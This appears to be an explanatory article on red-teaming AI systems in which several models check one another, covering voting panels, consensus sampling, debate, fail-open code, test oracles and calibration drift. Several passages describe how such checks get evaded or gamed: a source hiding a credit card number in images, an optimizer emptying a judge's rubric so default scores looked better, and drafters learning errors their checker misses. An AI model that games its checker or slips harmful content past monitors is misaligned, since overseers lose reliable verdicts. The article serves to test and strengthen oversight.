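# Red-teaming AI systems in which several models check one another

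## What a multi-model checking system is and what it has to do

A multi-model checking system is a set of AI models in which at least one examines, votes on or argues against another's output before anyone uses it. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. The drafter is the model that writes the answer. A checker is any model that passes, fails or scores the draft; researchers also call it a judge, a critic or a verifier. Some systems add a dissenter, a checker assigned to argue against the draft or the majority. The arbiter, which can be a model, a fixed rule or a person, decides when the others disagree.

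Companies build these systems because language models make mistakes in fluent, confident prose and because paying a person to read everything is expensive. Asking the model that wrote a draft to check its own work would be cheaper, but it works badly. *Graduated Dissent* (Brilliant, 2026) cites experiments by Tsui in which 14 models could correct an error presented as outside text but failed to correct the same error in their own output 64.5% of the time. A second model does receive the draft as outside text, but nobody can tell from the system's diagram whether it will catch the error.

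### The main designs

The simplest design has one drafter and one reviewer. Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that compiles reports from the web and from a company's own files, has an option of this kind called Critique. As Microsoft describes it, OpenAI's GPT writes the report and Anthropic's Claude then works over its structure, completeness and citations before delivery. Claude improves the draft as well as checking it, so a tester would have to compare the text before and after, and could not just count objections. The company's announcement, by gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, gives a score 7.0 points above the best previously published system on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. But that system was Perplexity Deep Research, a different product, and the comparison leaves open how much of the gain came from the review. For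 that one would want Researcher with Critique on and with Critique off. (There is also a mode called Model Council, in which, according to Microsoft, GPT and Claude research the same question and the user gets both full reports plus a summary. That more or less makes the user the arbiter.)

A voting panel has several checkers and goes with the majority. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three models (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade answers one assertion at a time. The paper also reports what happens when each judge is left out in turn. Without Gemini, the other two agreed in 88.9% of cases, which was enough to settle the verdict, and Gemini's vote decided the other 11.1%.

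Panel members do not need to read the draft they are checking. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had each model solve the problem alone, took the most common answer, and treated a split panel as a sign that the problem needed escalation. For the main test, one model, Qwen3-235B, wrote twelve candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu compared ways of choosing among them. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the panel's choice was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates. A majority vote among Qwen's own twelve answers scored 36.7%, and having a single model score the candidates gave 30.0%. On graduate-level science questions, the panel's lead over the majority vote shrank to 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice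 letters, which advice about a contract rarely provides. Correlated mistakes also reduce the number of effective votes on a panel, from nine to two in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) introduces consensus sampling, which uses probabilities instead of votes. It relies on a language model's ability to compute how likely it would have been to produce any given text. The designer assumes that at least *s* of the *k* models are safe, without knowing which. A program picks a model at random, draws an output from it and computes that output's probability under each of the *k* models. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all *k*.

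Suppose there are three models, two of them presumed safe. If all three give an output a probability of 2%, the ratio is 1 and the program accepts it. If one model gives it 30% and the other two give it 0.1% each, the ratio is about 0.01 and the program almost always rejects it. After a rejection, it draws another output, up to *R* times, and then abstains.

Kalai and his co-authors prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, their system's chance of returning one is at most *R* times the average chance under the *s* safest models, where *R* is the number of tries allowed. The system can also abstain, and how often it does depends on how far the safe models' outputs overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9 to the power *R*, or 35% with ten tries. On long free text, even harmless language models may hardly overlap. The paper's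 image experiment used 30 prompts and three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in its pictures. No doctored picture got through, and abstention fell from 37% at *R* = 1 to zero at *R* = 4. However, the attack was deliberately simple, and 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%.

Consensus sampling is a tool for rare and deliberate harms such as hidden messages or planted security holes. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, which shares the paper's title, Kalai (2025) concedes that the guarantee means little when good models go wrong about 5% of the time, since multiplying 5% by ten gives 50%, which is too high to be useful. Ordinary mistakes in answers about contracts occur at about that 5% rate. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method's frequent abstentions and its weakness when an attacker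 manipulates the unsafe models, and offers a variant that always returns an output. Where a person is available to handle hard cases, always returning an output seems a doubtful improvement, because abstention is how those cases would reach the person.

In a debate, models argue for and against a draft and an arbiter rules on the arguments. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) does this for clauses that a model has extracted from contracts. The system's judge decides what to add and delete, and it runs on the same underlying model as the extractor, Gemma 4, so both may make any misreading that comes from Gemma itself. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) limits the arbiter's role more strictly. Its adjudicator makes no arguments, holds no position and has no access to the debaters' assigned personas. For each challenge and rebuttal, it can rule for either one or return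 "unresolved". Without that last option, an arbiter has to name a winner even when neither side has supported its case.

An assigned dissenter objects because its role requires it to. Management researchers have long recommended a devil's advocate as a remedy for groupthink, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people who argue a case they do not believe often argue it superficially. The best-known AI version is in MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). One of its five simulated physicians, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it. MAI-DxO is a borderline example of a multi-model system, since a single model plays all five physicians.

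With OpenAI's o3 as that model, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 79.9% of difficult published cases at an average cost of $2,397 in visits and tests. Without the panel, the same model got 78.6% at $7,850. The panel's most accurate configuration added about seven points and cost $7,184. These figures are for all five roles together, so they don't show how much Dr. Challenger contributed. A newer version reached 83% in October 2026, against 36% for general physicians. Сизов (2026) adds in a Ukrainian news report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, that by the study's own data much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models.

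Built-in scepticism can also do damage. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues had one model draft an answer and then criticise it within a single response. This falls outside the definition of a checking system, but it isolates the effect of the critic's role rather well. Truthfulness scores rose by 6.12%, but scores on a test of bias detection fell by 6.10% because the models dropped conclusions that the context supported and gave neutral answers instead.

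Running every check on every draft is wasteful if most drafts are fine. Graduated dissent, the protocol that Brilliant proposed in March 2026, keeps the expensive checks for cases where models disagree. Two or more drafters ("proposers") answer in separate contexts, so that neither sees the other's reasoning. A comparator, probably another language model, then estimates how far the answers diverge, relative to the divergence that is normal for the subject. What happens next depends on the result:

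- Level 0: the answers agree on conclusions, key steps and assumptions, and the system accepts a synthesis of them.
- Level 1: they differ, but by less than a set threshold. The system takes the majority position and attaches a note for the human reader. (With only two proposers, the minimum, it is unclear what the majority would be.)
- Level 2: they differ by more than the threshold. Each proposer writes the strongest case it can for the other's position and then criticises that case. If the dispute survives, an outside check such as a proof checker or a run of the code settles it. Where no suitable check exists, a person gets the dispute with the full record.

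The proposal is for mathematics and technical reasoning. It included no results, but Brilliant committed in advance to a test on 1,000 derivations, 800 with one planted error each and 200 correct ones as controls.

The comparator cannot distinguish two proposers that are wrong in the same way from two that are right, so their answer goes through at level 0. Brilliant lists this among the ways the design can fail. Yet the proposed procedure sets the threshold at a value that would have escalated, say, 90% of these shared errors, and it is hard to see how a measure of divergence could do that when the answers do not diverge. *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's agreement is suspect because its judges tend to miss the same false claims, and sends those acceptances to a check against evidence.

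### An invented example

Real systems often mix these designs. In a hypothetical example with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, a company uses four models to answer its clients' questions about their contracts. Model A drafts each answer, model B reviews the draft, model C argues against it, and model D reads all of this and decides. Cases that D cannot resolve go to a person. A produces 10,000 drafts a month, and 400 of them contain a material error, meaning one that could change what the client does. Examples include a wrong notice period or a missed exception to a liability cap.

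The share of incoming items that are faulty is the base rate, here 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. A draft counts as flagged if D rejects it or hands it to the person. The detection rate is the share of faulty drafts that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that it flags. Suppose these are 90% and 5%. A month then looks like this:

| | Flagged | Released to the client | Total |
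|---|---|---|---|
| Draft with a material error | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Sound draft | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 840 | 9,160 | 10,000 |

The system catches 360 errors and lets 40 pass. About 0.4% of the answers that clients receive are wrong, compared with 4% without checking. The system also flags 480 sound drafts. More than half of all flags are false alarms, even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%, because there are 24 sound drafts for every faulty one. If a lawyer spends ten minutes on each flagged draft, that comes to 140 hours a month.

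The base rate of faulty drafts strongly affects what share of flags are justified. If A improves until only 1% of its drafts are faulty and the checkers don't change, the system flags 90 faulty drafts and 495 sound ones. Only about one flag in six or seven is then justified, and a busy lawyer may well start approving flagged drafts without checking them properly.

Overall accuracy, the share of drafts the system sorts correctly, is a poor measure here. The example system sorts 94.8% of drafts correctly, but a useless system that never flagged anything would score 96%. Reports should therefore give the two rates separately, along with the base rate.

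### What red-teaming means for such a system

The term "red team" comes from security work. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes a red team as a group that simulates an adversary's attacks so that defenders can learn how to protect a system in real use. In AI, the term more commonly has a narrower meaning, in which a tester writes prompts to get a single model to produce harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon, and reports which attempts succeeded.

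A red-team exercise on a checking system is a planned attempt, by people who did not build the system, to find where it fails to catch errors or to disagree when disagreement is warranted. A tester might take a sound answer about a lease, change the notice period from 90 days to 30, and submit it as if A had written it. A test for harmful content would pass the altered answer, because nothing in it is offensive or dangerous. The tester wants to know whether B fails the draft, whether C objects to the notice period or only to the tone, and whether D acts on a good objection. These failures can also occur without an attacker. Most of the 400 faulty drafts in the example would contain unintentional errors.

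Sinha and colleagues are concerned with attackers, but one of their arguments also applies here. They point out that safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. The buyer of a checking system is hoping for the second outcome. Because a system can be more or less safe than its parts, testing B, C and D one at a time is not enough. For example, C can raise the right objection every time and still prevent no errors if D always sides with B.

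The table above could not show this. Suppose B is responsible for all 360 catches, and C's objections have never changed a ruling. The monthly figures would be the same as if C were responsible for half the catches. The difference would show only when B missed something and C, which the company is paying for as a second line of defence, failed to correct it. An exercise therefore has to include drafts on which B is wrong and C has good grounds to object. It also has to include sound drafts, since a system that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate.

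## What code review and integration tests can show, and where they stop

In the contract example, ordinary software connects the four models. It sends each draft to B, reads B's reply, passes the objections to D, and then releases or holds the answer. Engineers have long had methods for testing such software, and it makes sense to use them before planting wrong notice periods in drafts. These methods can show whether the checks are connected, but they show almost nothing about how well B spots a wrong notice period.

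### Code review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a program before it goes live. Here the reviewer would trace a draft from A to the client, look for any route that misses B, and work out how the program handles each reply B might send. This can reveal serious faults without running the program. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives sample code for a team of models that write software. The reviewing model has to end its review with "APPROVED" or "NEEDS_REVISION", but the program accepts the work if "APPROVED" appears anywhere in the review, so it would accept work that the model had rejected with "This cannot be APPROVED until the tests pass".

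Widely used systems have similar faults. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 popular open-source agent systems where the code calls a language model. STORM, which writes research articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" lets it through. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional policy check in which a model must allow an action, deny it or refer it to the user. The program treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request as "allow", which engineers call failing open. In the contract example, a system that failed open would send the answer to the client whenever the checker crashed.

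Weng and colleagues found checks both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 5.3% met every requirement that the job implied. The second figure overstates the security problem, because 83% of the gaps were excluded when the researchers kept only those with security consequences. Still, a reviewer who only confirmed that checks exist would pass most of these systems.

### Unit tests

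A unit test runs one piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. Real models are slow and their replies vary, so engineers usually replace them with mocks, which return scripted replies. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends mocks for this reason.

In one of Roitman's unit tests, a critic reviews a recommendation to give 20 units of insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is normal. The critic's reply is scripted as "REJECT: dosage exceeds safe limit", and the test passes if the program records a rejection. This shows that the program can read a verdict, but not that the real critic can judge an insulin dose, because the script supplies the medical judgement. For B, a team would script an explicit fail, an empty reply, a refusal and a verdict in the wrong format, and check that the program never records any of them as a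 pass.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automated optimizer that was rewriting the instructions of an LLM judge, which rated software from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then no longer contained ratings, so the program filled in a 3 for everything without giving a warning. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real scores had been, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system adopted the empty rubric. A unit test with an unreadable reply would have exposed the default value, but someone would still have had to decide that it was wrong.

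Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten widely used agent systems and found that the existing tests ran, on average, 44% of the lines that handle model output. When they inserted small faults into that code, the tests caught 34% of the faults, with rates for individual systems ranging from 4% to 71%.

### Integration tests and fault injection

An integration test runs several pieces together. In the example, it would confirm that C's objection reaches D in full and that a rejection by D prevents release. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports the kind of fault such tests should catch: a typo in a configuration file could have silently dropped a verifier and turned a failure into a pass. None of the 76 verifiers had the error, but the researchers added an assertion to check for it. An assertion suits this problem because it only has to test whether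 a name matches.

Fault injection means breaking part of a system on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Engineers first used it to imitate hardware faults and later extended it to distributed software, including live systems, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can delay a model's reply, make the call time out, or return garbled output.

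Suppose the call to D times out for one draft in 200, and the program then releases the draft. Fifty answers a month would go out without a ruling, and about two of them would contain a material error. A red team that submitted 200 drafts would have a 37% chance of seeing no timeout, but an engineer could force one and see the result on the first try.

A wrong notice period is a different sort of fault, because the draft arrives on time and in the right format, and the software reports no error. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests such faults, which it calls "wrong-but-plausible" outputs, separately from timeouts and garbled replies. The table shows which questions about the example each method can answer.

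| Question | Code review | Unit test with a mock | Integration test | Fault injection | Red-team exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does every draft reach B? | Yes, if the reader follows every route | No | Yes, for the routes it runs | No | Only by inference |
| Does the program read B's verdict correctly? | Often | Yes, for the scripted replies | For the replies that occur | For garbled replies | Only by inference |
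| Does D's rejection block release? | Often | No | Yes, for the routes it runs | Only during a failure | For the drafts submitted |
| What happens if B or D times out? | Often | For one component | If someone scripts a timeout | Yes | Only if one occurs |
| What share of material errors does the system catch? | No | No | No | No | Yes, as an estimate |
| How often does it flag sound drafts? | No | No | No | No | Yes, as an estimate |
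| When B misses an error and C objects, does D listen? | No | No | Only that the objection arrives | No | Yes, as an estimate |

### The test-oracle problem

Every test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which software engineers call an oracle. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle is the correct total. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that correctness for AI agents is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that an agent can give several different replies to the same question, all of them acceptable.

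A test with wrong expectations can be worse than no test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that such a test passes on faulty code, and cites experiments in which tests that models generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, down from 25%. A team that asked a model to write tests for B from B's current verdicts would run the same risk, because the tests would treat B's mistakes as correct.

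A lawyer can supply the oracle, or expected result, for a single draft, such as the lease answer with the altered notice period. But the company wants to know how many of next month's 400 faulty drafts the system will catch, and nobody has a list of those. Testers can only use a sample to estimate the detection rate across all faulty drafts.

Roitman's book contains a test that shows the difficulty well. A mock worker returns the sentence "The study by Smith et al. (2019) proves X", which stands for a fabricated citation, and a fact-checking critic reviews it. The test passes if the system refuses the output and gives "unverified_citation" as the reason. (There are surely real studies by a Smith and others from 2019, so a critic that looked it up might have an excuse.)

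If the fabricated citation, Smith et al. (2019), is a random sample of the fabrications the critic will meet, a critic that catches 70% of them will pass the test 70% of the time and one that catches 95% will pass 95% of the time, so a single pass barely helps distinguish them. Statistically, one pass is compatible with any detection rate above about 5%. Repeating the test a hundred times would show only how reliably the critic catches this citation, and it might catch it every time while missing subtler fabrications. Estimating the overall detection rate requires many different planted errors.

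A rate of 70% is realistic. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well twelve language models could judge bibliography entries, some genuine and some invented or altered, without looking anything up. The models caught between 48% and 92% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91%, so a test with one fabricated citation would hardly ever distinguish them. But Claude wrongly flagged 16% of the genuine entries and DeepSeek 70%. Roitman's test has no genuine citation, so it could not reveal that difference either.

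### Three changes that passed Anthropic's checks

A well-documented case from 2026 shows how much can get past good engineering practice. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about its coding assistant, Claude Code, to three separate changes. Claude Code is one product, not a panel of models that check one another, so the case is not evidence of how often such panels fail.

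On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and the company had judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

The second change contained a programming error. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn after that, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. User reports prompted the investigation. Two unrelated experiments made the fault hard to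 reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, usually, 100 words in its final reply. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating complaints about quality, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* attributes the missed problems to a narrow evaluation set, staff using different builds from the public, and a bug that appeared only in sessions left idle.

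Anthropic then ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble. The reviewer found the reasoning bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging for automated review, but it is only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes to examine and which repositories mattered. The account doesn't include the number of attempts or false alarms.

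Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that is itself a team of agents, which search for bugs in parallel and then verify one another's findings. It reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but gives no figure for the bugs the agents miss. Engineers' feedback can't supply that figure, because they can only mark the findings they see. The missing figure matters more as models write more of the code. Claude now writes about 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

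### Evaluations that run on every build

Many engineers would object that this describes how software testing used to work. A team can now collect a few hundred drafts with known errors, run them through the real models whenever someone changes the system, and refuse to release a version that catches too few errors. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends running automated evaluations for each change to an agent and each model upgrade, with repeated trials because results vary. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* also advises teams to turn every incident in live use into a permanent test.

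In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) lets such a test return "inconclusive", as well as pass or fail, when there are too few runs to tell. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a ten-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, so one check of 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Those prices are for complex agents, though. Bhardwaj's own 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each, and a short answer about a contract would probably cost closer to that.

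The objection is largely right. An evaluation set that includes both sound drafts and drafts with planted errors measures detection and false-alarm rates just as a red-team exercise does, so the last three rows of the table would also need a "yes" under integration tests. A broader evaluation, not a red team, exposed the harm from Anthropic's word limit.

The remaining difference is where the cases come from. An evaluation set contains errors that people have already thought of or seen, and developers tune the system until it passes. Red-teamers look for errors that aren't in the set. Any they find should be added to it so that they are easy to test again. Anthropic warns that automated evaluations can create false confidence if they don't match real use, as later happened with its word limit. Tests that run on every build also won't run when an outside supplier changes a model but the company's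 code stays the same, so calibration drift can go unnoticed.

### What red-teaming cannot replace

Red-teaming cannot prove that a veto always blocks release. If D rejects 200 drafts and the program holds all 200, the veto could still fail 1.5% of the time. If all releases go through a single line of code, an engineer can settle the question by reading and testing that line.

A red team working from outside may also find a failure without finding its cause. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents queried online data services that sometimes ignored a filter and returned too many records without warning. A judge model reviewed the agents' work in four settings, which varied in whether the judge saw the results of an extra check on the record counts and whether its verdict could block an answer.

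When the judge had neither the results nor the power to block answers, 71.7% of answers were wrong. The figure was 71.2% when the judge saw the results but its verdict was only advice, and 70.8% when it could block answers but couldn't see the results. With both, the figure fell to 6.1%. An outside tester would have measured about 71% in three of the four settings and could not have told from that number whether the judge lacked evidence or the agents were free to ignore its verdict. The company in the contract example could face the same problem if answers kept going out despite C's sound objections. An integration test would show whether D was weighing those objections badly or the program was never passing them on.

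## Why calibration drift escapes ordinary software tests

Suppose the company has fixed every fault in the software that connects its four models, and all its tests pass. The checkers' verdicts can still become less trustworthy from one month to the next, even if nobody changes the code. This is easiest to see if B gives each draft a numerical score instead of a pass or fail.

### What calibration measures

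Let the number be B's estimate of the probability that a draft contains a material error. B is well calibrated if about 20% of the drafts that it puts at 20% turn out to be faulty, about 90% of those that it puts at 90%, and so on. To find out, lawyers read a random sample of 1,000 drafts and find material errors in 40. Sorting the sample by B's estimates gives a reliability table:

| B's estimate | Drafts | Faulty drafts | Share faulty |
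|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| 20% | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 50% |

B's low estimates are accurate, but its high ones are overconfident. Only half of the drafts that it puts at 90% are faulty.

Expected calibration error summarizes such a table in one number, the average gap between B's estimate and the actual share, weighted by each row's share of all drafts. Here it is 0.90 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The result is small because 90% of drafts are in the row where B does well. It gives little sign of the 40-point gap in the bottom row, which contains the drafts the system is most likely to hold back.

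The Brier score is the average squared difference between B's estimate of the chance that a draft is faulty and the outcome, which is 1 for a faulty draft and 0 for a sound one. A perfect score is 0, and B scores 0.035. A checker that gave every draft a 4% chance of being faulty without reading any of them would score 0.038, so by this measure B adds very little.

Yet B has good discrimination, meaning that it tends to give faulty drafts higher scores than sound ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, also called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty draft gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and B reaches 0.86.

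Changing B's 20% to 12% and its 90% to 50% throughout reduces the calibration error on this sample to zero and the Brier score to 0.027, but the c-statistic stays at 0.86 because the order of the drafts is the same. Calibration can also get worse while the order stays the same, and a team that tracks only discrimination won't notice. In *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of surgical risk scores, Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) point out that a well-calibrated model may be more useful than a poorly calibrated one that discriminates better.

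### The clinical evidence

Medical statisticians met this problem years before language models began checking each other. Hospitals use formulas to estimate a patient's risk of death or complications, and these formulas become less accurate over time. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls the worsening match between predicted and observed event rates "calibration drift", citing *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017). Davis and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. All seven kept their discrimination but overpredicted the risk of kidney injury, and in the regression models the overprediction grew.

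EuroSCORE, a formula for predicting deaths in hospital after heart surgery, is a clear example. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By 2011, the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The average prediction had gone from about a third too high to nearly three times the actual rate. EuroSCORE's c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

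EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery. Its predictions rose over the years because patients were older and more of them had recently had heart attacks. Meanwhile, improvements in anaesthesia, surgical technique and aftercare made surgery safer. A unit test of EuroSCORE would have passed every year, because the same patient data still produced the same number.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The c-statistic of one system, which predicted transfers to intensive care, was 0.82 before launch and 0.81 in the first six months, but its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. (The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means the predictions are too extreme.) Kopanitsa calls this early stage "silent calibration failure".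 Later the c-statistic fell to 0.78 and the slope to 0.71.

A checker built on a language model can drift for the same reasons as these formulas, and also because the model, unlike a printed formula, can change.

### What makes a checker drift

The company may replace B with a newer model, or the supplier may do so without telling anyone. Many suppliers offer dated names, which are meant to stay with one version, and aliases, which they point to newer versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine suppliers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a central list of the version behind each alias. DeepSeek has used the alias "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions since May 2024.

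A model served under a dated name may still change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which suppliers serve their models, and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment in the reply. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The average rate was 0.86 per endpoint per year, ranging from none at OpenAI to 2.2 at Fireworks. No supplier confirmed a particular change, although one said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and different probabilities after "x" don't prove that verdicts on contracts would differ.

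An often-cited earlier example is weaker than it looks because, according to Chauvin and colleagues, the study behind it compared two explicitly different versions of GPT-4. The study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) repeats this finding and describes the drop as happening "without any version change".

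The weights can also stay the same while the answers get worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. The company admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Editing a prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose the lawyers complain about trivial flags, so someone edits B's prompt to tell it to flag only errors that matter to the client. B then raises fewer false alarms, but it may also stop flagging real errors when its confidence is low. In the software, the edit changes only a piece of text. The word limit that hurt Claude Code was also a prompt edit. Anthropic confirmed that the API, through which other companies use its models, was unaffected.

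The mix of inputs can change too. Say the system catches 95% of errors in answers about leases and 70% of errors in answers about employment contracts. If a fifth of all errors concern employment contracts, it catches 90% overall. If the company wins new clients and that share rises to three fifths, it catches 80%, although it handles each kind of contract as before. Missing information may matter even more. In Kopanitsa's four systems, gaps in the input data were more strongly associated with worsening calibration than changes in patient demographics were. The contract company might see something similar if clients began to upload contracts without their schedules.

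### When only the base rate changes

If B returns only pass or fail, the nearest thing to calibration is the share of its flags that are right. The same holds for the whole system. With detection rate *d*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the chance that a flagged draft is faulty is

*d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

In the contract example, this chance falls from 43% to 15% when A improves and the base rate drops from 4% to 1%, even though no checker has changed.

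The opposite case is more dangerous. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the system misses 100 errors a month instead of 40. But 67% of its flags are correct, so a team that tracks only this share would think the system had improved.

If only the base rate has changed, the repair is simple. A drop from 4% to 1% multiplies the odds that a draft is faulty by about 0.24, so an estimate of 50% should become about 20%. This requires knowing the new base rate and assumes that the remaining errors are of the same kinds as before.

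Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, met a case close to this with COVID-19. Survival was 77% among the hospital patients with whom they built and first tested their model, and 89% among later patients. The c-statistic hardly moved, from 0.772 to 0.758, but the average gap between predicted and actual survival grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. Adjusting one constant in the formula whenever the gap grew too large cut it to 2.1 points. (The first test used one hospital and the later one used twelve, so the survival rate was probably not the only thing that changed.)

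A test suite cannot reveal a change in the base rate of faulty drafts, however good its cases are. A suite with 20 faulty drafts and 20 sound ones has a base rate of 50% whatever clients are asking that month. The detection and false-alarm rates it measures are still correct.

### When the drafter learns to please the checker

A company that improves A will keep the versions that pass B more often. Some of these write better drafts, but others may just make mistakes that B doesn't catch. Suppose the number of faulty drafts falls from 400 to 300 a month, but the number the checkers catch falls from 360 to 200. Total flags fall from 840 to 685, which looks like progress, but the errors that reach clients rise from 40 to 100.

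It is uncertain how often this happens. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), a model revised 40 research proposals over six rounds with feedback from a judge. The proposals' scores rose, but the researchers found no sign that the gains depended on that judge's quirks. Their sample could not rule out a modest effect, and six rounds of revision put much less pressure on a checker than training a drafter on the checker's scores would.

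### What happened when researchers replaced the judge

Zhang and Yang's main experiment tests the common assumption that a newer judge will be stricter. They chose three pairs of model versions with downloadable weights, so that no supplier could alter them during the study: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. The judges scored 348 research proposals adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which human reviewers had already rated soundness and identified defects. A fixed set of 48 proposals, including 12 clean and 12 flawed ones, served as anchors for comparing the versions. The other 300 formed the pool.

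Zhang and Yang preregistered the study. Before each of six stages, they locked the prompts, settings and analysis code, so they could not pick a convenient analysis after seeing the scores. They also logged 17 amendments. The study used 14,882 calls to judges in all.

The assumption failed. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one by about 0.3 standard deviations on both the anchors and the pool. The new Mistral was also more lenient on average. The new Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, where the result was compatible with no change. Newer judges weren't reliably better, either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared neighbouring releases of MiniMax and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy in any of nine comparisons.

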